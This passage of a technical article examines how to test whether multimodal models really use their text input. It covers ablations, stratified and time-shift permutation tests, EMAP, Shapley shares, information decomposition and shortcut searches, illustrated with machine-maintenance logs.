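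To separate the effects of the column and the text, the researchers set the column to zero and left the text in place. MM-TSFlib's error rose by 1.52% (95% confidence interval 1.21% to 1.85%), compared with 1.87% (1.50% to 2.29%) when they switched off both. The column therefore accounts for most, and possibly all, of the gain.

For TATS, the same step raised the error by 20%, but mostly because setting the column to zero can halve the forecast. If the network and the column both predict 10, the forecast drops from 10 to 5. The 7.5% increase from switching off both is a fairer estimate, though it includes anything the text branch contributes regardless of content.

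Aurora doesn't use the text column. In this audit, its average error was the same to three decimal places with the text branch on and off. Training did update the branch's weights, but the branch spread its attention almost evenly over its inputs whatever the text was.

These averages hide some variation. The researchers ran TATS and MM-TSFlib with eight forecasting networks. For individual networks in MM-TSFlib, replacing the text changed the error by up to 2.4%, which is more than the average gain from the whole text branch. Averaging squared errors also gives the most weight to the fields with the largest errors, so text could help in a field with small errors without changing the overall error much. The result is most reliable for TATS, where no network's error changed by more than 0.01%.

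### Poor text or poor training

Text collapse has two explanations, each with a different remedy. Sridhar and colleagues found that the texts in Time-MMD hardly differ from one row to the next once a language model has turned them into vectors. On a diversity measure where higher values mean more distinct rows, the texts scored only 0.008 with one language model and 0.031 with another. Many of the texts begin with the same long preamble. A model can't learn to respond to differences that its training data barely contain, so the researchers recommend richer text.

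The rival explanation is that the text adds little to the model's predictions, whatever the quality of the data. *Does Text Actually Help?* argues that past values leave little error for the text to remove. If so, a model could ignore even well-written, varied text and still predict nearly as well.

Suppose a series has a variance of 100, of which its past values explain 95 and the text could explain one of the remaining five. Using the text properly would cut the remaining error by a fifth, from five to four, but that is only a hundredth of the original variance. Early in training, nearly all of the improvement comes from the past values. Later, the numerical part of the model can keep lowering the training error by fitting noise, and the text part may never learn anything useful.

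Effective rank gives a way to measure the collapse. Pass many different texts through the text branch and stack the output vectors as the rows of a matrix. The matrix has singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$, which give its extent in each independent direction. With $q_i=\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\Big)$$

If the outputs spread equally in ten directions, the effective rank is 10. If one direction accounts for 99% of the spread and another for 1%, the effective rank is about 1.06, so the branch produces almost the same vector, or multiples of it, for every text. The calculation needs no labels. A healthy branch would also give similar outputs for similar texts, so a low value shows that the branch has discarded differences between texts only if the text vectors entering it have a much higher effective rank.

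A repair called REST-TS trains the text on what the numbers leave unexplained. In the example above, the text part would have to predict the remaining variance of five, and the numerical part could no longer do the job for it. If $f(x)$ is the forecast from the numbers, the text part $g$ learns to minimise

$$\big(y-f(x)-g(t)\big)^2$$

with $f$ held fixed. (This is the simplest form of the idea.) Nothing in it creates information. If every row has the same text, the best that $g$ can do is to predict the average of the remaining errors, which is a single number.

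Because of that limit, an engineer can test which explanation fits a given dataset by training the text part on the remaining errors and then swapping the texts between rows. If swapping now makes held-out forecasts worse, the text contained usable information that ordinary training had missed. If it still makes no difference, the text may be uninformative, or the language model may be unable to extract the information it contains.

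The two explanations can also both be true of Time-MMD, since a model can learn little from texts that are all similar and gains little from using them when the numerical data already predicts well. But similar texts can't be the whole reason for the audit's results. Text from a different field is plainly different from the original, so a model that had learned to use its text should have reacted to it, even if only by making worse predictions.

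In *Fidel-TS*, another forecasting benchmark, correctly aligned text did help. This supports the view that the match between text and series matters, and it shows that text collapse is not inevitable. Together with the mixed results of *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?*, the 2025 study described earlier, it also suggests that results on one benchmark, good or bad, are a poor guide to results on another.

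For a maintenance log, the more worrying explanation is that the last few sensor readings predict the next one very well, because successive readings are so alike. The notes matter mainly at the rare moments when something changes, such as a repair. A model trained to minimise average error on such data could ignore the notes almost completely and still score very well, even if every note were accurate and carefully dated.

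### What a gain over one input means

Developers usually support the claim that a model combines text and signal by showing that it beats a baseline with only one of them. Such a gain has two parts, which a third run with fixed, meaningless text can separate. Let $E_0$ be the error with the text branch switched off, $E_c$ the error with the fixed text and $E_t$ the error with the real text. Then

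$$E_0-E_t=(E_0-E_c)+(E_c-E_t)$$

The first part comes from everything the switch turns on other than the text's content, such as extra inputs or parameters. Only the second part depends on the words.

| System | Error, branch off | Error, fixed phrase | Error, real text | Gain without content | Gain from content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-TSFlib | 14.29 | 14.05 | 14.03 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| TATS | 14.18 | 13.19 | 13.19 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

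By the audit's figures, more than nine-tenths of MM-TSFlib's gain and all of TATS's fall in the first part of this division. The complete systems forecast better than the reduced baselines, which is useful to someone who only wants good forecasts, but that result is no evidence that either system used what the text said.

A gain in the second part would still not show that the model understands the text. Suppose a forecaster receives the vibration of roller R14 and a note that begins with the code R14. The code indicates the roller's usual vibration level, so the real note will beat a fixed phrase even if the forecaster ignores every word about the bearing. A heart-trace model that infers a patient's age from the signal and answers accordingly has the same problem. Both models use their two inputs but could be relying on an identity cue.

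The absence of a gain is also ambiguous. If a note repeats what the vibration shows, a model may rely on the note, the vibration or a mixture, with the same average error in each case. These models behave differently only when the two inputs disagree. After a fitter replaces a damaged bearing, a model that relies on the note will keep predicting outer-ring damage for as long as the old note stays on file.

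## Tests that break or replace the pairing

A replacement test swaps one of a model's inputs for something else, keeps the other fixed and measures how the output changes. It needs no fault labels, because the database already records which note goes with which recording. A test of this kind has four steps:

1. Fix the model, so that its weights are the same in every run.
2. Choose a replacement and state the hypothesis that it tests.
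3. Measure the change in the output, as well as the change in the error.
4. Compare the change with a null distribution, which is the range of results that chance would produce if the hypothesis were true.

Retraining a model after replacing its text tests whether the original text was necessary, not whether the original model relied on it. A forecaster trained on meaningless text may do as well as one trained on real reports even if the latter relied on the reports, for instance because they repeat what past values show. Sridhar and colleagues kept Aurora's weights fixed when they replaced its text, but they trained MM-TSFlib and TATS afresh on each kind of replacement. They also found that TATS's published code blocked the training signal to the layer that processes text, leaving it at its random starting values. They fixed this before their tests because it could otherwise have explained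 why the model didn't respond to text.

In *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), Li, Wen and colleagues compared both approaches on models that rate answers to questions about images. Average accuracy was 91.4%, and it fell by 2.8 points when they removed the images only from the test, by 1.4 when they removed them only from training, and by 1.2 when they removed them from both. They then split test questions from other datasets by whether a text-only model got them right. Models trained with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the questions the text-only model got wrong, although some of those may be hard for any model. An engineer could split a maintenance log in the same way, using a matcher that is given only asset names.

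The third step includes the output because accuracy can hide a change, as Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) explain in *MM-SHAP*. If a model is wrong with both the real recording and a blank one, its accuracy stays the same even if the real recording caused the first mistake. In matching tasks, a model that correctly rejects a mismatched note and recording will usually reject the note with a blank recording too, so the recording seems not to matter. Comparing the similarity scores largely avoids both problems.

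### What each replacement tests

| Replacement | Hypothesis: the output does not depend on... | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Empty text or blank recording | whether the input is present | The model may never have seen an empty input |
| The same phrase in every row | differences between the texts | The phrase may push every output in one direction |
| Random noise | any structure in the signal | Noise is unlike any training recording |
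| Recording from another asset | which recording it is | The machine and the fault change together |
| Another recording from the same asset | the asset's condition at the time | Both recordings may show the same fault |
| The same asset's note from another date | the event that the note describes | The old note may still be true, or another analyst may have written it |
| Deleted phrase | that phrase | Other words may carry the same information |
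| Paraphrased phrase | the wording, as opposed to the meaning | The paraphrase may change a technical term |

Noise is easy to generate, but we learn little from a drop in the score, as with the EEG system SemKey. A model that recognises rollers only by their resonance will fail on noise, which lacks that resonance, but so will a model that recognises damaged bearings. The result is more informative when the score doesn't drop.

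Another recording from the same asset is a much better choice. The resonance of roller R14 stays the same, so if a note about outer-ring damage fits a recording of R14 with a damaged bearing better than one with a healthy bearing, the asset's identity can't explain the difference. The two recordings should be made at similar speeds and loads, because a change in either could also explain it.

Deleting a phrase from a text tests whether the model relies on it. Suppose a gearbox note reads "BPFO clearly visible, check at next stop" and has a similarity of 0.60 to its recording. Deleting "BPFO clearly visible" lowers the similarity to 0.57, while deleting "check at next stop" lowers it to 0.31. The larger drop suggests that the model relies on the stock phrase, but any deletion also shortens the note and may leave an odd sentence. The engineer should therefore delete many other phrases of similar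 length and use the resulting changes in similarity as the null distribution.

A phrase can still be a spurious cue even if deleting it barely changes the similarity. If the analyst also uses a distinctive abbreviation, either the phrase or the abbreviation may be enough to identify the gearbox, and deleting only one will have no effect. Deleting both would show that the similarity depends on them.

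Parcalabescu and Frank also used captions with one altered phrase, such as a different number or action, so that they no longer fitted the image. The equivalent in a maintenance log is to replace BPFO with BPFI. The writer's style, the site and the grammar stay the same, so a model that uses the meaning of the terms should now give higher scores to recordings of inner-ring damage.

### How to count shuffles

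Shuffling the pairs many times gives a null distribution for the whole dataset. Suppose an engineer re-pairs notes and recordings at random $B$ times, and $b$ of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

If notes and recordings are unrelated, the real pairing is one more random pairing, so after $B$ shuffles its score is equally likely to have any of the $B+1$ ranks. If none of 999 shuffles scores as high as the real pairing, $p$ is 0.001.

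Many programs report $b/B$ instead, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* how harmful this is when there are many tests. If researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 will have a p-value of zero by chance, and no correction for multiple testing will remove them. For a maintenance log with 2,000 phrases, the corrected 1% threshold is 0.000005, so a phrase needs at least 199,999 shuffles before it can pass.

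According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula is exact if the shuffled arrangements all differ from each other and from the original. If arrangements can repeat, it gives slightly too large a $p$. A small dataset also limits how low $p$ can go. With three assets and two notes each, shuffling within assets can give only eight arrangements, so $p$ can't be below 1/8, however many shuffles the engineer runs.

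A score that looks close to chance can still be well above it. For *QuAnTS*, Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2025) built questions about recordings of human movement and checked whether a language model could answer them without the recordings. It got 64.5% of the yes-or-no questions right, which they describe as close to random guessing. But if a third of their 15,000 test questions are of this type, chance would rarely move the score more than about 1.5 points from 50%, so the questions almost certainly contain clues to their answers. Adding the recordings didn't improve the score on these questions, which was then 62.9%.

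A low p-value also doesn't mean an effect is large. The rise in Aurora's error with empty text had a p-value of 0.019 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.005% to 0.040%. The change is probably real but far too small to matter to a forecaster.

### Shuffling within assets

A global shuffle can pair any note with any recording, so it breaks both the link to the fault and the link to the asset. A stratified shuffle re-pairs notes and recordings only within groups, such as those from the same asset, so it breaks only the link to the fault.

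Suppose a model has to pick the right note for each recording from 20 candidates, two from each of ten assets, and is right 40% of the time. The engineer then shuffles the pairs and counts how often the model picks the note now paired with the recording. A stratified shuffle within assets lowers the score only to 36%, so 31 of the 35 points above chance (5%) remain, and only four depend on the particular event. A global shuffle lowers the score to chance, which on its own could make the model seem to have learned much more about faults than it has.

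These numbers follow from the model's picks: the right note 40% of the time, the other note about the same asset 32% of the time, and a note about a different asset 28% of the time. A random shuffle swaps an asset's two notes half the time, so the expected score is 36%, halfway between 40% and 32%. If the engineer always swapped them, the score would be 32% and the gap would grow from four points to eight, with no change in the model. Anyone who publishes such a gap should therefore state whether the shuffle could leave notes in place. Either way, when the model picks a note about the right asset, it picks the right note 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

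Shuffling within sites isn't enough. Suppose the ten assets are divided equally between two sites, and 92% of the model's picks come from the correct site. A shuffle within sites spreads each site's ten notes evenly over its recordings, so the score drops to 9.2%. An engineer who used only this shuffle would attribute 31 points to the event instead of four. Shuffling within assets also keeps the site fixed, since each asset belongs to one site.

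A four-point gap can also be due to chance. In a test with 200 recordings from 100 assets, if the picks are independent, the scores after stratified shuffles would have a standard deviation of about three points, and roughly one shuffle in ten would score as well as the real pairing. With 2,000 recordings, the standard deviation would be about one point, and a four-point gap would be convincing.

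Identity cues don't account for all 31 surviving points. If R14 has had outer-ring damage twice, swapping the two notes still leaves each recording with a correct description. The other four points may reflect differences in season, load or analyst between the two events, rather than faults. The engineer can shuffle within the same asset and season, but the groups soon shrink to a single note. These notes can't be swapped, so they bring the shuffled score too close to the real one, and the engineer has to exclude them. That would leave few of the Swedish mills' 319 notes.

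### Shuffles that keep the order of time

As in the test of phrases against metadata, the units are the notes, so the shuffle should move all the recordings paired with a note as a block. Otherwise the shuffled scores will vary too little, and the real score will look more unusual than it is. *Independence Testing for Temporal Data* (2019) shows that shuffling blocks gives a test that becomes valid as the series get longer. In its simulations of two unrelated series, where each value depended on the previous one, 70 time steps were enough.

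Another option is to shift one whole series in time, which preserves its order. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, compares the association at the true alignment with the association at every shift from $-N$ to $N$ steps. Let $m$ be the number of shifts, including zero, at which the association is at least as strong as at the true alignment. If the series are independent and one of them is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, then

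$$P(m\le M)\le\frac{M}{N+1}$$

With $N=19$, the result is significant at the 5% level if the association is stronger at the true alignment than at every other shift. Harris simulated pairs of unrelated series that stayed in one state for several steps at a time. A standard test for independence usually detected a link between them, while the shift test detected one in 10 of 1,000 runs. When the series were linked, the shift test detected the link in 869 of 1,000 runs.

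For a maintenance log, the engineer would shift all the notes about one asset by the same number of days. Six months of signals contain only nine separate 20-day windows, so a test on one asset can't give a p-value below 1/9. Shifting the notes for three assets independently gives 729 combinations, which is enough if the assets don't share stoppages or other events.

How the shuffle works determines what it tests. Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, reconstructed features of a spoken story from the EEG of 121 listeners. One of the highest correlations came from the story's loudness filtered to a very narrow band of frequencies, which contains almost no information about speech but is easy to reconstruct. They compared four ways of finding out what correlation to expect by chance:

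| Method | What happened to the null distribution |
|---|---|
| Shuffle single time points | Much too narrow, because it destroys the slow rhythm of speech |
| Shift the series and wrap the end round to the start | Average above zero, because small shifts leave the series partly aligned |
| Keep the strength of each frequency but scramble its timing | Broad and smooth, but without natural features such as sudden onsets |
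| Use a real segment from another part of the story | A single peak, with natural variation between segments |

They recommend the last method, which corresponds to using a real recording from another date. They also advise checking that the null correlations average zero. When few segments are available, they transform each null correlation $r$ to $\operatorname{artanh}(r)$, fit a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and use it to set the threshold. On average, this threshold was within 0.51% of the value from the full null distribution, which contained 100,000 correlations for most segment lengths.

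Recent work has made shift tests faster and stricter. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) uses a Fourier transform to calculate the correlation at every possible shift at once, though the p-value can't be smaller than one divided by the length of the series. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) removes the effect of other known variables from both series before shifting, and excludes very small shifts. In one application this gave a p-value of 0.0175, about three times the p-value from shifting the raw series. For a machine, the known variables would include speed, load and season.

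None of this makes the test reliable for a bearing that wears steadily for six months, because the vibration is not stationary. Shifting the notes moves descriptions of early damage onto recordings of late damage, so the true alignment may score higher than the shifted ones merely because both series have a trend. Exchanging whole histories between similar rollers would avoid this, but it would also break the link between the notes and the asset they describe.

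### Additive projection

Shuffles show whether the pairing matters. Another group of methods measures how far a model combines its two inputs. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, proposed EMAP, which replaces a model's output with the closest sum of a text part and a signal part. For $N$ pairs of notes $t_i$ and recordings $s_i$, and a model $f$, the new output is

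$$\hat f(t_i,s_i)=\frac1N\sum_j f(t_i,s_j)+\frac1N\sum_j f(t_j,s_i)-\frac1{N^2}\sum_{j,k}f(t_j,s_k)$$

The first term is the note's average output over all recordings, and the second is the recording's average output over all notes. The last term subtracts the overall average, which the first two would otherwise count twice. Hessel and Lee prove that no other sum of a note-only term and a recording-only term has a smaller squared difference from the model's outputs over all $N^2$ combinations. If accuracy falls when $\hat f$ replaces $f$, the model was gaining accuracy from the combination of inputs.

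They tested it on images and text:

| Task | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy after EMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial task that requires both inputs | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Questions about images, VQA 2.0 | 70.3% | 40.5% |
| Questions about images, GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% |
| Sentiment of Twitter posts | 80.9% | 80.7% |

EMAP shows that the full model hardly needed to combine text and image on the Twitter task, even though it beat a simple additive model by almost five points, which would normally be taken as evidence that it did combine them. The result was similar for five of the other six social-media tasks.

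EMAP needs no labels, but measuring the loss of accuracy requires a known correct answer, such as the true pair or the next sensor value. For $N$ pairs, EMAP needs $N^2$ model outputs, or 250,000 for 500 pairs. This takes a lot of compute for a model that processes both inputs together, but little for a contrastive model, which encodes each note and recording once. Many of the combinations are unrealistic, such as a gearbox note with a roller's vibration.

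An unchanged score also doesn't mean that the model ignores one input. For example, a forecaster might take the usual vibration level from the signal and subtract a fixed amount when the note reads "bearing replaced". This forecaster uses both inputs sensibly, but EMAP leaves its predictions unchanged.

EMAP can't show whether a matching model relies on faults or on identity cues. Suppose the model gives a similarity of 1 when a note and a recording come from the same roller and 0 otherwise, and the test has one pair from each of two rollers. Every row and column of the similarity matrix averages 0.5, so EMAP changes all four similarities to 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Accuracy drops from 100% to chance because the model combines text and signal, but it combines them only to check whether two asset names match.

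### Shapley-based shares

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players according to how much each adds. *SHAPE* (2022) treats each type of input as a player and the model's accuracy as the winnings. Let $v$ be the accuracy with the inputs in brackets and zeros in place of the rest. The text's value is

$$\phi_T=\tfrac12\big[v(T)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(T,S)-v(S)\big]$$

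which averages what the text adds by itself with what it adds to the signal.

Parcalabescu and Frank's MM-SHAP instead treats every word and image patch as a player, and uses the model's output as the winnings, so it needs no right answers. The text's share is

$$\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|}$$

An input with $p$ parts has $2^p$ possible subsets, so the method samples $2p+1$ of them at random. CLIP used text and images about equally, LXMERT relied more on images, and versions of ALBEF relied more on text. Earlier accuracy-based studies had disagreed about whether such models rely more on text or images.

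The results of both methods depend on what replaces a missing input, and a recording of zeros can be as unlike the training data as noise is. A share also doesn't show how large the effect is, since a model that barely responds to either input can still score 50–50. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) adds uncertainty intervals to Shapley values, which helps with small samples but not with the choice of replacement.

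InterSHAP separates the effect of each input from the effect of combining them, and reports the combined effect as a fraction of the model's overall behaviour. *InfMasking* (2026) uses it to check whether a new training method increases that fraction. With two inputs, the combined effect is

$$v(T,S)-v(T)-v(S)+v(\varnothing)$$

In the retrieval example, accuracy is 40% with both inputs and falls to chance, 5%, when either or both are blank. The 35 points above chance are split equally between text and signal, at 17.5 each, and the combined effect is also the full 35 points. Yet 31 of those points remain when the pairs are shuffled within assets.

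### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition asks where the information about some target $Y$ comes from. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) sets out the usual equations. With $I$ for mutual information, $T$ for text and $S$ for signal,

$$\begin{aligned}I(T,S;Y)&=R+U_T+U_S+C\\ I(T;Y)&=R+U_T\\ I(S;Y)&=R+U_S\end{aligned}$$

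$R$ is redundant information, which either input provides on its own. $U_T$ and $U_S$ are the information unique to the text and the signal, respectively. $C$ is synergistic information, available only from both together.

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so researchers need a further definition. A common one, BROJA, considers every joint distribution that preserves the text-target and signal-target relations. The synergy is the real total information minus the smallest total among those distributions. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) notes that other definitions can give different answers for the same data, and *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews the competing measures.

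An identity cue can appear as either synergy or redundancy. For example, two rollers might be equally common, and the text and signal might reveal only which roller they come from.

| Target | Information from text | From signal | From both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a random note and recording come from the same roller | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit of synergy |
| Type of fault, if each roller always has its own type | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit of redundancy |

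The three equations determine the parts in both cases because no part can be negative. Neither input contains any information about the bearing except through the roller's name. Even so, an engineer might take the synergy in the first row as proof that the model combines its inputs intelligently, or the redundancy in the second as agreement between the analyst and the sensor about the fault.

Synergy is measured relative to a target, which is a problem when there are no labels. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* describes a result for data in which some notes and some recordings have labels, but no complete pair does. Such data generally give only upper and lower limits on the synergy. An engineer without any fault labels can use the next sensor value or the model's own predictions as the target. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information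 Decomposition* (2026) uses the model's predictions, masking one input at a time. The result then describes the model's behaviour rather than the information in the data.

Exact calculation is practical only for simple data, so most recent work is on estimation. The 2025 normalizing-flow method uses neural networks to transform the data into a Gaussian form that is easier to analyse. *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives direct formulas for Gaussian data with several sources. Asset codes and fault names are categorical, so they fit a Gaussian model poorly. *InfMasking*, from November 2026, sorts the encoders' vectors into a limited number of categories and estimates BROJA synergy from these categories and the task labels. If the categories are coarse, they may keep a strong resonance but lose a faint knock.

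Calculating these measures on pairs from a single asset would prevent its code and resonance from affecting the results, but it requires many notes about that asset, as does training on such batches. Shuffling notes within each asset requires only two notes per asset, because it pools the results across assets.

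## Searching for shortcuts that nobody has named

In a replacement test, someone has to suspect a particular phrase, such as "check at next stop", before deleting it from the notes. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), many methods for removing shortcuts also work only on shortcuts that someone has already identified.

Researchers look for possible shortcuts in three main ways. They describe the data automatically and check which descriptions go with high scores, watch what a model learns first, or look for patterns in explanations of its outputs. Most of this work uses images, so an engineer has to adapt it to vibration data.

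### Describing the data and testing each description

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, search for unexpected associations in models that match images with text. Suppose that all the images show televisions and the query is "expensive". A captioning model describes each image, a language model lists the objects and descriptors in each caption, and a clustering step merges synonyms. The model under test then ranks the images by how well they fit the query. For each descriptor $e$, the method compares its share of the $k$ top-ranked images with its share of all images:

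$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

The researchers repeat this on 1,000 random resamples of the images. They normally report a descriptor if the shift is at least five percentage points and its 95% interval excludes zero.

Captions contain mistakes, but these need not matter. Suppose that the captioner mentions a feature in a share $\alpha$ of the images that have it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't. If the feature's true share is $p$, the captions mention it in $\beta+(\alpha-\beta)p$ of the images, so on average

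$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a true shift of 20 points shrinks to 10 but keeps its direction.

The derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for the top-ranked images as for the rest. That may be false, because the captioner and the model under test can share biases from similar training data. If 30% of the images in both groups have the feature, but false mentions rise from 10% overall to 20% among the top images, the captions will show a false shift of seven points. The guarantee for finite samples is also weak, since with 100 top images out of 2,000 it covers only expected shifts of more than about 15 points at 95% confidence.

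The experiments are more encouraging. Parent and colleagues turned a random half of their television photographs grey and searched for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was grey, which would happen by chance about once in a million searches. When they removed the black-and-white direction from the query's vector, grey images made up about half of the results. They also tested 15 associations from one collection of faces on another collection. Fourteen had the same direction in both, although the shift for "shirt" fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

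In a third test, they used 16 descriptors per query to predict which images would rank in the top 5%. On average, the predictions scored a random top image above a random other image 93% of the time, compared with 79% for the best competing method that needs no labels. But a relevant descriptor would also predict the ranking, so this doesn't show that the descriptors are spurious.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tests models that answer questions about images, and it gets its candidate cues from a language model instead of captions. For an object such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 proposes 32 things that often appear in the same picture as possible cues. Further questions remove unsuitable proposals, such as parts of the hydrant. For each remaining cue, an object detector ranks photographs of hydrants by how clearly the cue is present. The model under test is then asked whether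 it sees a hydrant in each of the $K$ photographs with the strongest cue and the $K$ with the weakest. The difference in accuracy between the two sets is the cue's gap, and the method reports the cue with the largest gap.

On COCO photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time when the selected cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. The detector used to label cues adds little error. Its labels matched people's in 93% of COCO images and 90% of ImageNet images, and accuracy gaps calculated from the two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.988.

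Choosing the largest gap is a more serious problem, because the largest of many gaps is large even when the gaps are random. To measure this effect, Hosseini and colleagues took the largest gap from 16 random rankings of the same photographs. The table gives average gaps in percentage points. HardImageNet is a set of photographs with strong misleading cues.

| Model | HardImageNet, selected cue | HardImageNet, random | COCO, selected cue | COCO, random |
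|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.9 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.2 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 13.2 | 7.4 | 16.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 | 9.1 | 20.4 | 10.6 |

Random rankings reproduce more than half of every gap, and nearly all of Qwen2-VL's gap on HardImageNet. An engineer can avoid this inflation by using half of the data to choose the cue and the other half to measure its gap.

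Automatic proposals can also be mostly wrong. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly and prompted the same model to judge whether a spurious cue explained each mistake. It identified a cue in 1,717 cases, but human reviewers accepted only 194 of them, or 11%. The researchers then generated ten images with each cue and ten without, and kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the cue. This last filter is lenient. If three models were each right half the time on both sets, with independent errors, a harmless cue would pass about 35% of the time. About 67 of 194 harmless cues would therefore pass by chance, though 124 is still well above that.

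All three groups worked only with images. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues warn in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) that general captioning models may fail even on industrial images, and that they work better for distinct objects than for slight, continuous differences. A vibration spectrum resembles their training data even less than an industrial image does.

Measurements and metadata can replace the caption. Spectral descriptors include the overall vibration level, the energy in each frequency band and the height of particular peaks. Operating conditions include speed, load and temperature, and metadata include the asset, sensor, season and time since the last repair. For a continuous descriptor, the engineer can subtract the overall average from the average of the top-ranked recordings and divide the result by the standard deviation. A program can make these comparisons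 without a captioner's mistakes, but it will find only cues that are on the list of descriptors.

Suppose an engineer ranks 2,000 recordings by their similarity to "BPFO". Outer-ring peaks occur in 10% of all recordings but 60% of the top 100, and the gearbox's hum occurs in 10% and 50%, so the search flags both. The hum may be common in the top 100 only because the gearbox has more damaged bearings, so the engineer repeats the search on the 1,800 recordings without outer-ring peaks. If the hum is still much more common at the top, visible damage can't explain it, and the hum is worth checking with a replacement test.

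### Watching what a model learns first

Another way to search starts without descriptions. If a shortcut is easier to learn than the real correspondence, a model should learn the examples that contain the shortcut early in training and become unusually confident about them.

Koebler and colleagues use confidence. They train a classifier and calculate the entropy of its output for each training image,

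$$H(x)=-\sum_c p_c(x)\log p_c(x)$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the probability of class $c$. Low entropy means high confidence. They keep the images with the lowest entropy and mark the regions that most raised the predicted score. A language model that can read images then compares these regions with an expert's description of the class and flags the irrelevant ones.

The method was tested on knee X-rays, using training data in which half of the healthy knees but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones had a hospital tag. Of the images it selected, 56% had a tag, compared with 25% of a random selection and 2% of the images with the highest entropy. The comparison with 25% overstates the method's success, because a selection of only healthy knees would have tags in about half of its images even if the classifier ignored the tags. Comparing within each class would be fairer. The second stage also depends heavily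 on the language model. Its judgments of flagged regions were correct 87% of the time with GPT-4o, 100% with GPT-5 and 42% with GPT-4o-mini.

A classifier's errors can reveal hidden groups in a similar way. In Just Train Twice, engineers train a classifier briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and then train a second classifier on data where those examples appear more often. If most damaged bearings are in the gearbox, the first classifier may predict damage from the gearbox's hum. Its errors will then be healthy gearbox bearings and damaged roller bearings, which contradict the shortcut. Engineers don't have to name the hum as a shortcut, but they need fault labels to find the errors.

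In *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) train a contrastive model without labels to give two altered versions of the same image similar vectors. They measure how well the model has learned an image by how similar its two vectors are. In one test, they added noise to small photographs, and the type of noise matched the object in 95% of them. The model learned these photographs faster than the others. The researchers then showed the model the examples it learned slowly more often, which improved later classification on three image datasets with spurious correlations.

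A model trained on notes and recordings already calculates the probability that it gives to each recording's own note. An engineer can save this value after every pass through the data and check whether the pairs the model learns quickly differ from those it learns slowly in asset, season, analyst or spectrum. This would need no fault labels, but neither Koebler and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tried their methods on sensor data.

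The premise that shortcuts are easy to learn fails in two cases common in maintenance. One is a broken cable, which can produce a signal so unusual that a model learns it almost at once. In the first worked example of contrastive training, the recording from the sensor with the broken cable already had a probability of 0.99, so a search for confident pairs would select it first, even though its link to the words "broken cable" is real. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) found that spurious features harm a model only if they are easier to learn than the real ones. That doesn't mean every easy feature is spurious, and an engineer who gave less weight to every quickly learned pair would lose good evidence of cable faults.

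The opposite case is a rare shortcut that the model learns late. For example, the supplier's name occurs in only two of 10,000 notes, both paired with recordings from the same group. The model sees the name only twice in each pass through the data, so it may take many passes to learn those pairs, and a search among examples that it learns early or predicts confidently will miss them. Showing the model slowly learned examples more often could strengthen the link. If the two pairs appear ten times as often, the model gets as much practice with the supplier's name as with a word that occurs in 20 notes. The spurious score described earlier can be used to test such a word, but only after someone suspects it.

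Searching a model's weights for shortcuts has a similar blind spot. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) subtracts a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and extracts the main directions of change. Under the paper's assumptions, this recovers the spurious factor without labels. The guarantee becomes uninformative if that factor doesn't dominate what the model learned, and two notes among 10,000 are unlikely to do so. A domain expert also has to decide whether a direction is worth removing.

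### Clustering explanations and internal features

Researchers use the name "Clever Hans" for models that give right answers for the wrong reasons, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' posture. To find such reasons, they calculate how much each part of an input contributed to the output, repeat this for many examples and cluster the resulting explanations. If the explanations for a group of X-rays all highlight the same corner, there may be a tag there. The method works only if a shortcut leaves a recognisable pattern in the explanations and a person sees that the pattern is irrelevant.

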